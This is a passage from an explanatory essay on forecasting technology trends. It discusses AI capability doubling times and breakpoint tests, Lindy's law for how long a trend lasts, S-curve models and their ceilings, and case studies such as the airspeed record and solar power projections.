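The three doubling times implied horizons of about 9, 11 and 15 hours by early April 2026, four and a half months after Opus 4.5. Globaia, a website that charts trends in AI, reports that the longest horizon METR measured for a model from that month was roughly 17 hours, which is closest to the fastest rate's prediction. But this is only one model, METR considers its own measurements unreliable at this level, and a record-setting release can easily sit above the trend. According to Poleg, the fitted doubling times with the April data included were about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023, so the estimate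 since 2023 had hardly changed.

A METR researcher had a similar experience with the long window. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the researcher notes that the 2019–2025 rate implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The researcher's own forecasts for software engineering looked much too conservative a month after they were made.

### Testing for a break

A forecaster can test whether the rate changed instead of choosing a window by eye. The test fits a breakpoint model, two straight lines that meet at some date, and checks whether the improvement in fit over a single line justifies the extra parameters.

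*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research institute Epoch AI, applies this to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The index has an arbitrary scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the rate of progress is measured in points per year.

Epoch AI started with 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept only those that set a new record, which left 17. It then tried 5,000 possible break dates, fitted a pair of joined lines for each, and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared error. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it.

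Epoch compared this model with a single line using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each parameter. The model with the break scored 47.0 and the single line scored 50.4, where lower is better. Epoch converts the difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning that the data are 5.7 times as likely under the model with the break.

That is moderate evidence. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, the model with a break had the better BIC about 80% of the time. The 90% interval for the date of the break ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and progress after the break was between 1.3 and 3.1 times as fast as before. A forecaster can use the finding that progress sped up, but has much less reason to rely on the exact size of the speedup.

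Searching for the date of a break adds another problem, because even in data with no break, random scatter will make some date look best, and a search over thousands of dates will find it. BIC penalizes the date as one ordinary parameter, which may be too small a penalty. Testing a date fixed in advance for a good reason, such as the release of a new kind of model, would be fairer, but few people have such a date in mind before they see the chart.

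*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, shows how unstable the date of a break can be. It fits METR's horizons better with a broken line than a straight one, and puts the break around February or March 2024. That is earlier than the obvious cause, the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview, that September. A commenter predicted that the break date would shift if some of the points were missing. When the author repeatedly dropped a random fifth of them, the middle 90% of break dates ranged from the start of 2023 to May 2024, so the timing is weak evidence about the cause.

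Another commenter proposed setting the odds of a break before looking at the fit, for example 4 to 1 against, and then updating them. Epoch's Bayes factor of 5.7 would turn those odds into about 1.4 to 1 in favour. Someone who thought a break likely from the start would end up far more confident on the same data.

Forecasting data that the fit hasn't used gives more convincing evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) scored several curves this way on four measures of AI capability. On three, the best forecasts came from separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning coding benchmark, had no detectable break, but it covered only about a year of earlier models.

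The three measures that agree are not fully independent, because all of them lean towards programming and mathematics, where developers have concentrated their training. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the 2024 break in both Epoch's index and METR's horizons may be an artefact of how both are measured, since people design benchmarks with the current models in mind. This is a fair reason not to count the two as separate confirmations, but it doesn't explain why the speed-up appeared in 2024.

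There may already have been another break. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic, which Globaia summarizes. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, its models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since. The ratio of the new rate to the old is 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. It is hard to tell so soon after the change whether the rate has increased lastingly or the index jumped once and then returned to its old rate, and the two imply very different forecasts for 2028.

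### How long the trend will last

A regression or a random walk gives a rate and an error, but both methods assume that the same process continues for the whole forecast. Its duration is another parameter, and a forecaster who leaves it out is in effect assuming that the process never ends.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, proposes Lindy's law as the default for someone who knows nothing about the process behind a trend. By this rule of thumb, a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has.

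Suppose a trend has lasted t years and the forecaster has come across it at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the trend is to last at least s more years, its total life must be at least t + s, so the fraction already past can be at most t/(t+s). The chance of that is

t/(t + s)

An AI trend that began in 2019 and has lasted seven years has a 7/9 chance, or 78%, of lasting at least two more. The chance that it ends within two years is therefore 22%, which is the essay's figure. It has an even chance of lasting another seven years, so its median remaining life is seven years. The median is the more useful summary here because the mean is infinite, since the chance of a very long life shrinks so slowly.

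Laplace's rule of succession leads to nearly the same answer by another route. Suppose that each year the trend survives with some fixed but unknown probability p, and that every value of p is equally likely at first. After n years of survival, the chance of surviving k more is the average of p^(n+k) divided by the average of p^n, where both averages run over all values of p from 0 to 1. This works out to

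(n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

For n = 7 and k = 2, Laplace's rule gives the trend an 8/10 chance of continuing, and so a 20% chance of ending within two years. Counting in months instead of years gives 85/109, or a 22% chance of ending. As the time steps get shorter, Laplace's rule approaches Lindy's. The two rules agree only because both start from a similar kind of ignorance, so their agreement isn't independent support for the number.

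### Where the clock starts

The most damaging objection is that the answer depends on when the trend began, which the data don't establish. The essay notes that people date the current era of AI to 2019 somewhat arbitrarily. The table shows what other starting dates imply at the end of 2026.

| What the forecaster counts as the trend | Age | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| A century of progress in computing | 100 years | 2% |
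| AI progress since 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| The faster rate since Epoch's break in April 2024 | 2.5 years | 44% |
| The possible new rate since October 2025 | 1 year | 67% |

These answers can all be right because they are about different trends. Progress in computing could continue even if the rate since 2024 does not. A forecaster who uses the 89-day doubling time should therefore also use that trend's age, about two and a half or three years. Combining the fast rate from the short window with the long life expectancy from the whole series would exaggerate both the speed of the trend and the evidence that it will last.

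These formulas also count a speedup as the end of a trend. The slower AI trend of the early 2020s appears to have ended this way. A 22% chance of a change in the rate therefore covers both speedups and slowdowns.

The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is doubtful too. People take an interest in a trend when it becomes conspicuous or when someone claims it is about to stop, and those moments may cluster late in its life. Nobody knows how large this effect is for technology.

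Lindy's law also applies only to someone with no better information, as the essay stresses. A forecaster who knows what drives a trend can sometimes tell when the driver will run out. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January 2026 update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, took up a sizable share of developers' computing. For example, if that share starts at 1% and rises tenfold a year, it reaches 100% in two years, after which reinforcement learning's computing can grow only as fast as the total.

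Knowledge of inputs can also make a trend look more likely to continue. According to Globaia, METR's assessment of Anthropic saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the following 12 months, although METR's view of the bottlenecks had changed several times. A forecaster who accepts that judgment should assign a lower chance to a slowdown within a year than the trend's age alone suggests.

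The duration of a trend matters more the further ahead the forecast looks. Over one year, a trend that has lasted seven years has a 1 in 8 chance of ending, while the choice between METR's doubling times changes the forecast almost fivefold, so most of the effort should go into estimating the rate. Over ten years, the chance that the trend will end rises to 59%, so even a perfectly measured rate would probably be out of date.

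## S-curves and what makes growth level off

Lindy's law gives the odds that a trend will end but doesn't describe how. An S-curve models one way it can end, in which growth slows gradually as the quantity nears a ceiling.

### Solving the logistic

The logistic's growth rate is k(1 − A/L), which is an exponential's rate, k, multiplied by the unused share of the ceiling, L. For example, if an app spreads by word of mouth among L people, each user recruits k new users a year when hardly anyone has it. When 30% of people have it, 30% of the people a user talks to already have it, so the growth rate falls to 0.7k.

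To find the level at any date, divide the part already achieved by the part still to come, A/(L − A). Under the logistic equation, this ratio grows exponentially at the constant rate k. It equals 1 when A is half the ceiling, at a date we can call t₀. At time t the ratio is therefore e^(k(t − t₀)), and solving for A gives

A(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

The chess program's odds and chance of winning were related in the same way.

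L sets the curve's height, and t₀ moves it earlier or later without changing its shape. The rate k sets both the early growth and the length of the whole transition. As the technology goes from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, the ratio of the level reached to the distance remaining rises from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. This takes ln 81 / k, or about 6.3 of the early doubling times, so a technology that doubles every year at first needs a little over six years. The curve also makes the slowdown mirror the takeoff, which is a strong assumption because the two may have unrelated causes.

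### Earlier and later bends

The Gompertz curve, which goes back to an 1825 study of human mortality by the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz, drops the symmetry:

(1/A) dA/dt = k ln(L/A)

A Gompertz curve grows by kA ln(L/A) per year, where A is the current level, L is the ceiling, and k is the rate at which the growth rate itself decays. This yearly gain peaks when A is L/e, or about 37% of the ceiling, so more than half of the rise comes after the inflection point. The growth rate falls by the same percentage every year from the start, so the curve has no nearly exponential phase and bends from the first point on a logarithmic chart.

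The estimated ceiling depends heavily on whether the curve is logistic or Gompertz. If yearly gains have just peaked with the quantity at 100, the ceiling is 200 under the logistic curve and about 272 under the Gompertz curve.

In 1959 F. J. Richards proposed a generalised logistic, with an extra parameter ν that moves the inflection point:

(1/A) dA/dt = k(1 − (A/L)^ν)

The inflection point is now at (1 + ν)^(−1/ν) times the ceiling. Setting ν to 1 gives the ordinary logistic, and shrinking ν towards zero while holding kν fixed gives the Gompertz curve.

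| Curve | Inflection point, as a share of the ceiling | Growth rate is a tenth below its starting value at |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | 37% | no fixed level |
| Generalised, ν = 0.5 | 44% | 1% of the ceiling |
| Logistic (ν = 1) | 50% | 10% |
| Generalised, ν = 2 | 58% | 32% |
| Generalised, ν = 5 | 70% | 63% |

With ν = 5, growth looks almost perfectly exponential until the quantity passes 63% of its ceiling, when less than one doubling remains. A forecaster can therefore take a steady growth rate as a sign that the ceiling is far off only if there is some reason to expect a gradual slowdown.

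### Why growth levels off

A product stops spreading when it runs out of people to adopt it. The standard model of this is the one that Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, published in 1969:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought. Bass distinguished innovators, who buy regardless of what others do, from imitators, who buy because others have. The coefficient p measures innovators' tendency to buy, and q measures how much imitators' tendency to buy increases as more people own the product. Typical values are 0.03 a year for p and 0.38 a year for q.

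For a product that will eventually have 1,000 buyers, those values give initial sales of 30 a year, all to innovators. Once 200 people own it, the remaining 800 buy at a rate of about 85 a year, 24 of them innovators and 61 imitators. Sales peak after about six years, when 46% have bought, and then decline because fewer potential buyers are left. If p is zero, the equation becomes the logistic, though sales can begin only if someone already owns the product. If q is zero, the curve is not S-shaped, because sales are highest at the start.

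Growth can also level off at a physical limit or at the limit of a particular design. No lamp of any design can produce more than 683 lumens per watt. Incandescent bulbs stop far below that. Their tungsten filaments give more light per watt the hotter they get, but tungsten melts at about 3,400°C. LEDs avoid this limit because they have no filament.

Finally, the inputs may stop growing. If each doubling of performance takes twice as much research as the one before, performance on a constant budget grows in a straight line. On a logarithmic chart, this line flattens much as an S-curve does, but it has no ceiling and the yearly gains never shrink. AI developers depend on energy and data as well as money, and *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* observes that researchers keep finding new ways to generate data when the old sources run short, though nobody knows how long they can continue.

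The cause of a plateau matters because it determines whether more funding can help. Funding can restart progress that stalled on a flat budget or pay for the search for a new design, but it can't get a lamp past the physical limit of 683 lumens per watt. Subsidies can enlarge a market by lowering the price, but only until everyone who could use the product has it.

### From adoption to performance

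S-curves have the strongest support as models of adoption. Marketing researchers have fitted the Bass model to hundreds of products, and it has good reason to work because buyers influence one another and researchers can count the households that might buy. S-curves are harder to justify for performance, because nobody knows how many improvements to a battery, for example, remain to be found, and finding one may make the next easier or harder to find.

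*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) describes a theory in which demand for a product drives improvements in its technology, so performance follows the same S-curve as sales. This is plausible where sales pay for the research. But people still buy replacements after a market is saturated, and manufacturers compete for those sales by improving the product. Flat-screen televisions, for example, arrived long after most households in rich countries owned a television. Conversely, incandescent bulbs spread to nearly every home in those countries while their efficiency improved slowly, in steps of about 12% roughly 20 years apart by Sood and colleagues' estimates.

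A good S-curve fit to adoption data is therefore a reason to expect adoption to level off, but separate evidence is required to show that performance also follows an S-curve.

### The airspeed record

The airspeed record eventually leveled off. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* tentatively divides its history into three or four generations of engine, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each kind until it neared its limits, and then a better kind replaced it. Propellers, for instance, lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound. A forecaster who correctly identified this limit in 1940 and applied it to all aircraft would have badly underestimated how fast they would become, because the record went on to rise more than fourfold.

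It has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976, when an American SR-71 reconnaissance plane set it. The essay says that the last generation, which it calls ramjets, reached its limit there, and that nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. (The SR-71's engine was a turbojet that worked partly as a ramjet at high speed.)

The speed record for piloted aircraft that take off by themselves probably levelled off more because of a lack of will to build faster ones than because of engine limits. In 1967 the X-15, a rocket plane, flew at about 7,270 km/h. A bomber carried it into the air, so its flights don't count towards the record, but they show that piloted aircraft can fly much faster than the record. An S-curve fitted to the record might well put the ceiling near 3,500 km/h, but a forecaster couldn't tell from the curve that a large enough budget could raise that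 ceiling.

### Three tests of the performance S-curve

The best-known argument for S-curves in performance is *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986), by the management consultant Richard Foster. Foster argued that progress is slow while researchers master a new technology, quick once they have solved the early problems, and slow again as the technology nears its limits. In his account, established companies keep spending on ever smaller gains, and newcomers overtake them with a technology that is still on the steep part of its curve. His evidence was industrial case histories. In tyre cord, for example, DuPont went on improving nylon while its rival Celanese moved to polyester.

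Foster's horizontal axis was the effort spent on improvement, not time. Fast-growing budgets can offset falling returns, so a technology that follows a perfect S-curve against effort may not follow one against time. The case histories are also a weak test, because a writer who already knows which technologies were replaced can choose the ones that fit.

In the first of two 1992 papers on disk drives, Clayton Christensen compared how far different manufacturers had pushed the same component technologies before giving them up. Some got far more out of a component than others, so the point where progress leveled off depended on the firm as much as on the technology. He suggested that progress sometimes stops because managers predict that it will and move their engineers elsewhere. Firms that switched early to new components gained no clear advantage over firms that kept improving the old ones.

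Christensen (1992), in *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II*, found that newcomers did have an advantage in architectural innovation, which changes how a product's components fit together. Smaller disk drives were one example. They held less data than the established models, and at first they sold to makers of smaller computers, who cared about size. A chart of capacity alone would have shown them as inferior, with no sign that they were about to take over. This evidence comes from one fast-moving industry, but it counts against reading a flattening curve as a natural limit.

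In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested whether technologies follow an S-curve by tracing the performance of 14 of them in four markets: computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer. Most improved in irregular steps separated by long flat stretches, rather than along a single S. Rival technologies could also overtake each other more than once. Liquid-crystal monitors, for example, first overtook cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, fell behind for a few years, and took the lead for good in 2001.

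Sood and colleagues later collected records for 25 technologies in six markets, adding lighting and car batteries, and measured each technology by the best product on sale each year. They held back the last five years of each record and tested how well several models forecast them. These included their own model, which predicts the size of the next step and the wait before it, and a forecast of no change. The table gives the median error in the natural logarithm of performance, where 0.27 means the forecast was off by a factor of about 1.3. The forecasts in the last column also use other information, such as the number of competing technologies.

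| Model | Performance data only | With other information |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Bass | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| No change | 0.24 | – |
| Steps and waits | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Unlike the hindcasts of production costs, this test compares exponentials with S-curves directly, and on performance data alone the S-curves are more accurate. But the flat forecast beats them too. The most likely explanation is that many of these technologies happened to improve little in those five years, which favours any model that predicts little growth, whatever its shape. With the other information added, the exponential and the logistic are about equally accurate.

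A flat forecast soon becomes less accurate than the alternatives. In the same data, magnetic storage doubled about every 28 months. At that rate, a flat forecast would be off by a factor of nearly 20 after a decade.

The step model did best partly because its designers built it for data like this, in which the best product on sale often stays the same for years. The model is still useful for interpreting plateaus. Gas-discharge lamps went an average of 14 years between improvements, so ten years without one would have been no reason to think the lamps had reached a ceiling.

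### "Every exponential ends"

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, since no process can grow forever. People often use this point to answer forecasts of continued growth, and the paper objects that they tend to assume growth will start to level off just after the latest data point.

The essay gives examples of forecasters who did this repeatedly. United Nations demographers kept projecting that falling birth rates were about to flatten out, but in several countries they kept falling. Successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook* projected that additions of solar power would level off, but deployment continued to grow. Because the essay selected these examples as failures, they don't show how often such forecasts go wrong. A forecast in 1976 that the airspeed record would stall, for example, would have been correct. The failures do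 show that experts can be right that a ceiling exists but wrong for many years in a row about when the trend will reach it.

The essay therefore argues that anyone who claims AI will never reach a particular level should explain why. They might have a model of the inputs, such as data centres and better algorithms, in which growth stops short of that level. If they have no model, they should say why they aren't using a default like Lindy's law. This demand is fair, but it also applies to forecasters who extend an exponential to a given level, because they are assuming that the ceiling is above it.

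The ceiling is hard to estimate, but the date of the inflection point depends on it less than one might expect. If a quantity follows a logistic curve with an early doubling time of one year, the inflection point is about 3 years away for a ceiling 10 times today's level, 10 years away for 1,000 times, and 20 years away for a million times. Two forecasters whose ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand would therefore place the inflection point only about ten years apart.

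## Why an S-curve's ceiling is hard to estimate

A wrong ceiling may move the inflection point by only a few doubling times, but it eventually makes the forecast wrong by the same factor as the ceiling. If the ceiling is ten times too low, the long-run forecast will be too. The data that would reveal the mistake arrive only after much of the growth has happened.

### What early data can determine

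The logistic, A = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), has three parameters: the ceiling L, the early growth rate k and the inflection date t₀. Well before the inflection point, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1. Dropping the 1 leaves

A ≈ Le^(k(t − t₀)) = (Le^(−kt₀)) × e^(kt)

Well before its midpoint t₀, a logistic S-curve with ceiling L is approximately an exponential with growth rate k and a level of Le^(−kt₀) at time zero. Early data can determine the growth rate and the level, but infinitely many pairs of L and t₀ give the same level. For example, doubling L and moving t₀ later by ln 2 / k, which is one early doubling time, leaves the early curve almost unchanged.

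The table shows three logistics that share one early exponential, which starts at 1 and doubles every year.

| Year | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 200 | Ceiling 1,000 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 4 | 13.8 | 14.8 | 15.7 | 16 |
| 6 | 39 | 48 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 72 | 112 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 91 | 167 | 506 | 1,024 |

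In year 3 the first two curves are only 4% apart, although one has twice the ceiling of the other. Their inflection points come at 6.6 and 7.6 years.

A logistic falls below the exponential it initially follows, which has growth rate k, by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling it is 10% lower, a gap that ordinary noise can hide. The gap is even harder to see in practice because the forecaster has to estimate the exponential from the same data. A logistic doubles more than three times as it grows from 1% to 10% of its ceiling, yet an exponential with a growth rate 4% below k stays within 1.3% of it throughout.

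Biologists have the same problem. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) concludes from the exponential approximation that early data can't identify a logistic curve's ceiling. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) used both early and mid-curve data to estimate a ceiling, but the confidence region was extremely wide.

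If a technology followed a logistic curve exactly, perfect measurements would reveal its ceiling even early on, because growth would already fall slightly short of exponential. Few technologies follow a logistic exactly, though. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) gives the example of a curve that grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and only then slows down. Its growth before that point is the same whatever the ceiling, so even unlimited perfect data from that period would not reveal the ceiling. The paper also plots curves that coincide up to the inflection point and then approach different ceilings. If a fit to early data gives a precise ceiling, most of that precision comes from the equation the forecaster assumed.

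### How the error shrinks

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis measured how much of an S-curve a forecaster needs to see. They generated data from logistic curves, added random noise, and fitted logistic curves to the noisy data about 35,000 times. Because they knew the true curves, they could tabulate the errors for different amounts of noise and different portions of the curve.

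Their rule of thumb is that a forecaster who has seen at least half the curve, with readings accurate to within 10%, can be 90% confident that the estimated ceiling is off by less than 20%. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives the confidence as 95%. Either way, the ceiling can be estimated this accurately only when at most one doubling remains.

The ceiling is much less certain when the data cover only the first fifth of the curve. In *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19*, Debecker and Modis (2020) reproduce a chart of such fits from their earlier study. It shows that a growth rate 10% lower can go with a ceiling twice as high. This follows from the logistic equation, in which the relative growth rate has fallen to 80% of its early value when the curve reaches 20% of its ceiling. At the same point, a curve with twice the ceiling has reached only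 10% of it and grows at 90% of its own early rate, so it matches the latest growth if that early rate is 11% lower.

Debecker and Modis took this trade-off as support for their claim that slowing the spread of COVID-19 increased the total number of infections. This inference is mistaken because the simulations show how errors in two estimates are correlated, not what happens to an epidemic when its growth rate changes.

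### A bias towards low ceilings

Modis also warns that fitting programs generally put the ceiling too low, and more so when the data are noisy. To compensate, he makes several fits that weight the data points differently and keeps the one with the highest ceiling, within reason. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Wagenvoort (2026) measured this bias with 10,000 simulations at each stage of a logistic curve's growth. The simulated technology had an early growth rate of 0.3 a year and a noise level of 0.1, and each fit used 50 yearly readings.

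He compared two standard methods. One tries many ceilings L and keeps the one that brings the logarithm of A/(L − A) closest to a straight line, because the logarithm rises in a straight line when L is correct. The other, nonlinear least squares, minimizes the squared distances between the curve and the readings. The table shows the estimated ceilings, as multiples of the true ceiling, when the technology had reached only 5% of the true ceiling. The last row shows the estimates with a correction that Wagenvoort developed.

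| Method | Median estimate | Middle half of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.55 |
| Nonlinear least squares | 0.7 | 0.2 to 20 |
| Straight line, corrected | about 1 | 0.6 to 1.25 |

Nonlinear least squares had a better median forecast but was far less reliable. A few of its fits gave enormous ceilings, so its mean forecast was much too high even though its median was too low.

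With the straight-line method, the median inflection date was about three years too early. This is the same error as the low ceiling, since by the algebra above, a ceiling of 0.4L moves the inflection point earlier by ln(1/0.4)/0.3, or 3.1 years. A low ceiling has little effect on a short forecast, because the forecasts stayed close to the true curve for roughly five years, until it reached about 20% of its ceiling, and only then fell behind.

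The bias lasted until the data covered 30–40% of the curve. It also appeared with Gompertz curves and other kinds of noise, while the growth rate estimates were roughly unbiased.

Wagenvoort's correction uses those better estimates, the growth rate and noise from the first fit, to simulate many technologies, then fits each of them in the same way. If the fitted ceilings average 0.4 times the true ones, it divides the original ceiling estimate by 0.4.

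This correction works well in simulations where the noise has the assumed form and isn't too large. For world solar capacity, Wagenvoort estimates a noise level of 0.52, five times that of the main simulations, and warns that the correction is less reliable at that level. His corrected projection is 9,035 gigawatts by 2030. According to pv magazine's *Global solar additions hit 690 GW in 2025* (2026), the world had 2,960 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Reaching the projection would require adding more than 1,200 gigawatts a year for five years, about 75% above the record set in 2025, so the projection is probably too high.

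### Forecasts from 120 finished curves

When many ceilings fit about equally well, a forecaster can keep all of them instead of choosing one. Wagenvoort does this with a Bayesian method he developed with Farmer, Lafond and Joel Dyer. The method starts from a prior, a range of parameter values that are plausible before anyone looks at the technology. It then weights each combination of values by how well the combination fits the technology's record so far, and runs the combinations forward to get a range of forecasts.

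To set the priors, the researchers collected 1,362 historical records and narrowed them to 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. They chose the generalised logistic with ν = ⅔, which has its inflection point at 46% of the ceiling. When they rescaled each technology by its own ceiling, growth rate and date, this curve accounted for 93% of the variation. Any reasonable S-curve would account for much of it, though, because the data rise and level off.

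The forecast tests are stronger evidence. They started from the point when each technology had reached 5% of its eventual ceiling and used only the data up to then to forecast the rest. For the 68 technologies with enough early data, the central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even at horizons of up to a century in some cases. Forecasts made later in the curve were more accurate. The chosen shape had a lower median error than the logistic at every horizon. The Gompertz curve did somewhat better at short horizons, but its forecasts were systematically too low.

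The researchers also checked whether outcomes fell within the forecast ranges as often as they should. The outcomes mostly did, but the ranges were too narrow at the upper end, so the researchers widened them.

A factor-of-two error is small for a technology that still has a twentyfold rise ahead. But the sample excluded technologies that had completed less than 80% of their curves. The researchers also used the full records to choose the shape and adjust the ranges, so the tests weren't entirely blind.

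For solar power, the method implies with 90% probability that solar has reached between 0.3% and 14% of its eventual ceiling, with a median of 2.2%. The highest ceiling in that range is almost 50 times the lowest, because solar's record is still almost indistinguishable from a noisy exponential. Wind power's growth has already begun to slow, and its range is 12% to 63%, so its highest ceiling is only about five times the lowest.

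The median forecast is that solar will supply about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2050, with a 90% range from 13,000 to 470,000. In 2024, the world generated 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity from all sources.

### Levelling predicted too soon

The solar projections in the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *World Energy Outlook* were far too low. The main scenario in the 2018 edition had annual additions falling to 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). SolarPower Europe, a trade body, counted 664 gigawatts of additions worldwide in 2025, more than seven times as much.

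*A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's* World Energy Outlook describes how each edition, including the 2018 one, raised its starting point to match the latest figures but then projected roughly constant annual additions. On an S-curve, additions are roughly constant only around the inflection point, so each edition implied that solar was reaching that point just as the edition came out.

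Commercial forecasters also underestimated solar. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected annual additions to top out at 120–125 gigawatts through 2024, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. Actual additions in 2024 were about 595 gigawatts.

Wagenvoort suggests the bias in curve fitting helps explain such errors. That bias can't be the main reason for the IEA's errors, because the agency bases its scenarios on assumptions about policies and costs rather than on S-curves fitted to past data. Such assumptions can also err in the same direction. Wagenvoort cites a finding that nearly all the major models used in climate policy put the cost of solar plants in 2050 at around €1 a watt or more, although the average was already €0.995 in 2019.

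United Nations birth-rate projections were wrong in a similar way, but about a floor instead of a ceiling. South Korea's rate kept falling, from 1.24 children per woman in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests South Korea's rate may have flattened in 2025, while the rates in Colombia and Chile were still falling.

### Levelling predicted too late

Nuclear power is a clear case of the opposite error. In the early 1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have several thousand gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but the actual figure was about 350. Orders for new reactors had nearly stopped as costs rose and electricity demand grew more slowly than planners expected. The early growth in capacity showed little sign of either problem.

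Solar may now be a milder example. In 2025, SolarPower Europe forecast additions of 665 gigawatts in 2026, rising to 930 in 2029, according to DonanımHaber's *2025’te güneş enerjisi kurulumları 655 GW’a ulaşabilir*. A year later, SolarPower Europe cut its 2026 forecast to 612 gigawatts, 8% less than was added in 2025, and expected only 864 in 2030. Growth in annual additions had already slowed from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established*.

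The IEA still expects roughly flat additions, and this time it could be right. Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026) reports that the agency's latest forecast is 3,600 gigawatts over the six years from 2026 to 2031, an average of 600 a year.

Whether solar has reached its inflection point depends partly on why additions are falling. In pv magazine's *Global solar installations face first annual decline in eight years* (2026), the analytics firm GlobalData blames policy changes in a few large markets, especially China's move to market-based electricity prices. In Daily Sabah's *World to add less clean energy capacity* (2026), the head of the International Renewable Energy Agency blames electricity grids that can't carry all the available power. Additions could recover from a pricing change within a year or two, while limited grid capacity could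 hold them back for much longer, but neither would establish a permanent ceiling.

### Where to get a ceiling

The simplest way to set a ceiling is a free fit, which estimates L together with the other parameters. By Debecker and Modis's rule, this gives a useful estimate once the data cover about half the curve. Before that, the forecaster should at least report the range of ceilings that fit almost as well as the best one.

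Even when the ceiling is estimated from the data, the result depends on a judgment about what to measure. Modis fitted S-curves to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and to its cumulative revenue and got very different forecasts. Fitting an S-curve to quarterly revenue assumes that it will settle at a steady level, while fitting one to cumulative revenue assumes that quarterly revenue will eventually fall to zero. Statistical methods can't be used to decide which assumption suits a company like Microsoft.

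A physical or market limit can supply L from outside the data, and k and t₀ then follow from an ordinary straight-line fit. But such limits are usually only upper bounds. Knowing that at most 100% of households can buy a product doesn't help much if it will appeal to only 30% of them. Markets can also grow. Taking today's electricity use as the limit for solar would rule out Wagenvoort's median forecast, in which cheap solar power replaces fuel in heating, transport and industry.

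Market limits are still useful for trimming a forecast's extremes. Wagenvoort's median forecast for solar in 2050 roughly equals all the useful energy the world consumes today, and the top of his range is almost six times that. Reaching the top would require vast new uses for energy. His model contains no information about demand, so a forecaster who doubts that such uses will appear has good reason to lower the top of the range.

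Comparable technologies can provide a prior, as in Wagenvoort's method. They show which growth rates, noise levels and shapes are common, and so which forecasts would be unusual. They are much less informative about the ceiling, since the final length of a canal network doesn't help predict how many solar panels the world will want. The quality of a prior also depends on how similar the technologies are, and some technologies have few close matches.

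When none of these gives a convincing ceiling, the forecaster can ask what ceiling a particular claim requires. Wagenvoort does this for an IEA scenario in which the world reaches net-zero emissions by 2050, with solar capacity rising to 5,500 gigawatts by 2030 and 24,200 by 2050. Given solar's record so far, the scenario is unlikely if the ceiling is below about 25,000 gigawatts, and solar would probably grow faster than the scenario assumes if the ceiling is higher. People who disagree about the scenario can then focus on whether the ceiling is above or below that level.

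The remaining approach is to project the inputs that growth depends on, such as money, energy or materials, and estimate when one of them will fall short.

### Limits on AI's inputs

AI suits this approach because its progress has depended on rapidly growing computing power, which requires money and electricity. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reports that forecasters who study these inputs think developers can keep scaling up at the current rate for a few more years by building more data centres.

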